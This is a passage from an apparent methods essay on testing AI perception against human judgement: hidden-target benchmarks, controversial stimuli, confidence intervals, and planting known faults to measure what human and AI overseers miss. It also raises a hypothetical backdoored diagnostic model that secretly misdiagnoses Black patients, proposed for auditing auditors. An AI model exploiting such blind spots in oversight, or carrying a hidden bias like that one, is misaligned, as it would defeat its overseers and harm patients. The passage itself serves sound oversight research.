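Manheim argues from cases like this, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, that when human judgment is the only test of a system, we may lose the ability to tell how good it is at about the point where it overtakes us. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded the moves of chess programs, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs well. By the late 1990s this method would have failed, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess programs can still be ranked by playing each other, but many tasks have no such test. Medical treatment is a particularly hard case because if a system prescribed something better than any doctor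 would, the doctors would reject it and nobody would see the result.

Manheim allows for several exceptions. People can check a mathematical proof, count a self-driving car's accidents, or wait to see whether a patient develops cancer. Perception falls under these exceptions more often than treatment does, because a tumour is either there or not, whatever anyone says about the scan. For most questions of this kind, expense and delay are serious obstacles, but they don't make measurement impossible. The argument is stronger where the right answer is whatever people perceive. For example, nobody could show that a model is better than people in general at judging whether a face looks friendly.

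Checking judgements against later outcomes also takes care. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients the radiologist or the model flagged, it will record as healthy every patient whose tumour they both missed. It therefore also has to follow up a random sample of the patients neither flagged. Laboratory tests, where they exist, are quicker than waiting for outcomes. Guo and colleagues, for example, used blood tests to check readings of chest X-rays.

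A test designer can also hide a known target in a picture, so that the correct answer is known before anyone looks. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes some pictures made by having an image generator draw a scene around the shape of a word or an animal. Eleven models averaged 18.7% on twelve kinds of hidden or disguised target, while seven people scored 66.4% on a sample. The models averaged 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals, so a general inability to name animals does not explain their failures.

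Pu and colleagues threw out any picture in which people couldn't make out the target word. That step is unnecessary with a planted signal, because the word is known to be there whether or not anyone recognises it. If they had kept those pictures and scored them separately, they could have tested whether models can read words that people can't.

### Looking for failures in both directions

Suppose 1,000 questions have answers from an outside source. A person and a model both get 600 right, the person alone gets another 200, the model alone gets another 150, and both miss the last 50. The person scores 80% and the model 75%. If a researcher keeps only the questions the person got right, the person scores 100% and the model still scores 75%. If the researcher keeps only those the model got right, the model scores 100% and the person still scores 80%. The person's five-point lead becomes a 25-point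 lead in the first case and a 20-point deficit in the second.

Testers can avoid favoring either side by choosing items before either has seen them, or by collecting two sets, one that people find easy and models hard and one with the reverse, and reporting them separately. Kang and colleagues' results include both kinds of item. Even in the condition that suited people best, every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed. One model missed 353 that most people got right. People's failures were more concentrated than the models'. For the eleven strongest models that read picture and question together, 76% of the questions that the models got right and people missed came from three of the ten tests, which suggests that a zoom button would prevent many of these failures.

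Random items are an inefficient way to find such differences between good perceivers. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most two pictures in 100, so at least 98 of the 100 labels tell us nothing about which is better. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed making the disagreements on purpose. A controversial stimulus is an input built so that two perceivers give clearly different answers. To make a picture x that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score

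min{p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)},

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that A gives to a 7 and p_B(3 | x) the probability that B gives to a 3. If the two values are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B's value falls to 0.1, so does the score, which means that the picture succeeds only when both models are confident. The program needs no correct answer while it works. When the models disagree in this way at least one must be wrong, so a researcher has to establish the truth only for the finished pictures.

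Golan and colleagues did this for every pair among nine models that classify handwritten digits. They showed 720 of the pictures, along with 100 ordinary digits, to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. People saw no digit in many of the pictures that two standard classifiers had confidently classified as different digits, so both models had failed. The model that best predicted people's ratings of the 720 pictures had learned what each digit looks like and classified each picture by which digit would best account for it. Yet it was worse than the standard classifiers at predicting ratings of ordinary digits.

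In a second experiment, with seven models and small photographs of objects, the best model overall was again not the best on ordinary pictures. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. A researcher who tested only one kind of picture, ordinary or controversial, would have chosen the wrong model as best for the other kind.

These experiments treat people's answers as correct. That works for testing which model resembles human vision, but it cannot reveal anything that a model detects and people miss. Finding that requires settling the disputed cases another way, such as with a biopsy.

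*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. An image generator produced 1,008 object-like pictures, each of which two of the classifiers put in different categories. Sixty people chose between the same two categories. On pictures aimed at a given classifier, people agreed with it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while other people's majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

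The scores near 50% show only that none of the four classifiers stood out. For every picture, people had to choose between the answers of two classifiers, so the four scores had to average about 50%. A classifier that divided up the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, and its rivals below 50%. A more informative comparison is with seventeen other robust classifiers that the pictures weren't designed to target. These agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

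Nobody can directly calculate which image would most divide a person from another observer, but a model that imitates that person can stand in for them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned networks to copy the answers of 246 individuals to ambiguous digits. They then generated digits on which two people's models disagreed and showed them to those two people, who disagreed in the intended way more often than a random baseline. The same approach could in principle use a model of one radiologist to find images on which that radiologist and a diagnostic model disagree. The study is also a reminder that "human performance" averages over people who see different things.

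### Reporting items and uncertainty

If researchers publish a score for each kind of case as well as an overall score, a sports clinic can give more weight to results on wrists, and an airport can give more weight to missed bombs. Publishing every answer to every item also lets readers see which items two perceivers both get wrong, which an organisation needs to know before it pairs them.

Such detail rests on fewer data, so it needs error bars. Klein and colleagues show how to calculate them for error consistency, κ, by bootstrapping. Given results for 400 items, a computer draws 400 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates κ for the draw. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, roughly the size of the difference between people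 and machines reported in a well-known earlier study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items for each perceiver.

A reanalysis of a study comparing 52 models with people upheld its main conclusion that people's errors were more like one another's than like any model's. The order of the models was much less certain, since each model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been the second most human-like. When a study has few participants, it is also wise to resample both the participants and the items, as Reznik and colleagues did, because an unusual group of viewers can distort a result as easily as an unusual set of pictures.

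A perfect score has an error bar too. If a perceiver fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen cases without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails on 1% of cases has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If a system does get through 300 without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a system that handles a million cases a year, that could still mean 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

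The limit holds only for cases drawn at random from the same source. The imaginary passport scanner that always fails on one type of laminate, found on 1% of passports, has a 4.9% chance of passing such a test. Testing more random passports would probably expose this scanner, but it would not limit how often an attacker could succeed with a laminate that no ordinary traveller carries. Testers have to attempt deliberate attacks to learn about them, and a failed attempt shows only that this attacker did not get through in the time available.

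### Planting faults for overseers to find

An overseer's perception needs testing too, because its approval is weak evidence until someone has measured what it misses. Sandwiching tests whether people can get correct answers from a model overall. To find out which faults each overseer misses, an organisation can insert known faults of each kind into otherwise sound work, give it to each overseer as usual, and count how many of each kind go unnoticed.

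Suppose an AI system drafts inspection reports on electrical cabinets, and the reports include photographs and wiring diagrams. The numbers below are invented, though the first two rows follow the pattern of the studies on tracing lines and spotting generated video.

| Planted fault (100 of each) | Caught by human overseer | Caught by AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wire traced to the wrong terminal | 92 | 40 |
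| Photograph generated by AI | 25 | 90 |
| Reading copied wrongly from a meter | 70 | 85 |
| All 300 faults | 187 | 215 |

A manager who looked only at the last row would choose the AI overseer and let through 60% of the wiring faults. If the person checks the diagrams and the AI checks the photographs and readings, they catch 267 of the 300 faults. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which fault a report contains, because the work is divided by part of the report rather than by type of fault.

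The overseers also need to check some reports without faults, since an overseer that rejected every report would catch all 300 faults. Testing 100 faults of each kind gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Catching 92 of them is compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 96%.

Whether the manager should have both the AI and the person check the meter readings depends on how many faults they both miss. The AI missed 15 faults and the person missed 30. If the person also missed all 15 of the AI's, adding the person's check catches nothing new. If the person caught all 15, the two together catch every fault. Both cases are consistent with the totals, so the manager has to compare the results fault by fault.

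The choice also depends on cost. Suppose a human check of the wiring costs $5 per report, an AI check costs 10 cents, and an undetected wiring fault costs $2,000. The person catches 52 more faults in every 100 than the AI does. If one report in 100 has such a fault, using the person saves an average of 0.01 × 0.52 × $2,000 = $10.40 per report, for an extra $4.90. If only one report in 500 has one, the saving falls to $2.08 and the person is too expensive. The two checks break even at about one report in 210, so the manager also needs to estimate how common real faults are, which can't be learned from planted ones.

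Someone must record every planted fault and remove it before anyone relies on the report. People may look harder when they encounter a fault in every third report than when they encounter one a month, so planted faults should be rare and unannounced. But if only one in every 100 reports has a planted fault, collecting the 300 results in the table takes 30,000 reports.

The larger difficulty is that a test can omit faults nobody thought to plant. People tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, which are often mistakes they can see. It helps to have a separate team devise the faults without knowing how the overseers work. It also helps to examine cases where the overseers disagree, since these may point to a kind of fault nobody listed. Neither step will reveal a fault that every overseer misses.

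The company can pick approved reports at random and send a technician to open the cabinets. If 300 inspections find nothing wrong, then at 95% confidence no more than about 1% of approved reports contain a fault that such an inspection would reveal, including faults nobody anticipated. The estimate no longer applies once developers train the drafting system further on the overseers' approval.

Testers can also plant a fault in a model instead of in its reports. Banerjee and colleagues imagined a model that secretly uses race to misdiagnose Black patients. Researchers could build that model, keep it out of patient care, and give a hospital's auditors its output on old X-rays. If the auditors failed to find the pattern even with patients' records, the hospital would learn this before it had to rely on their audits.
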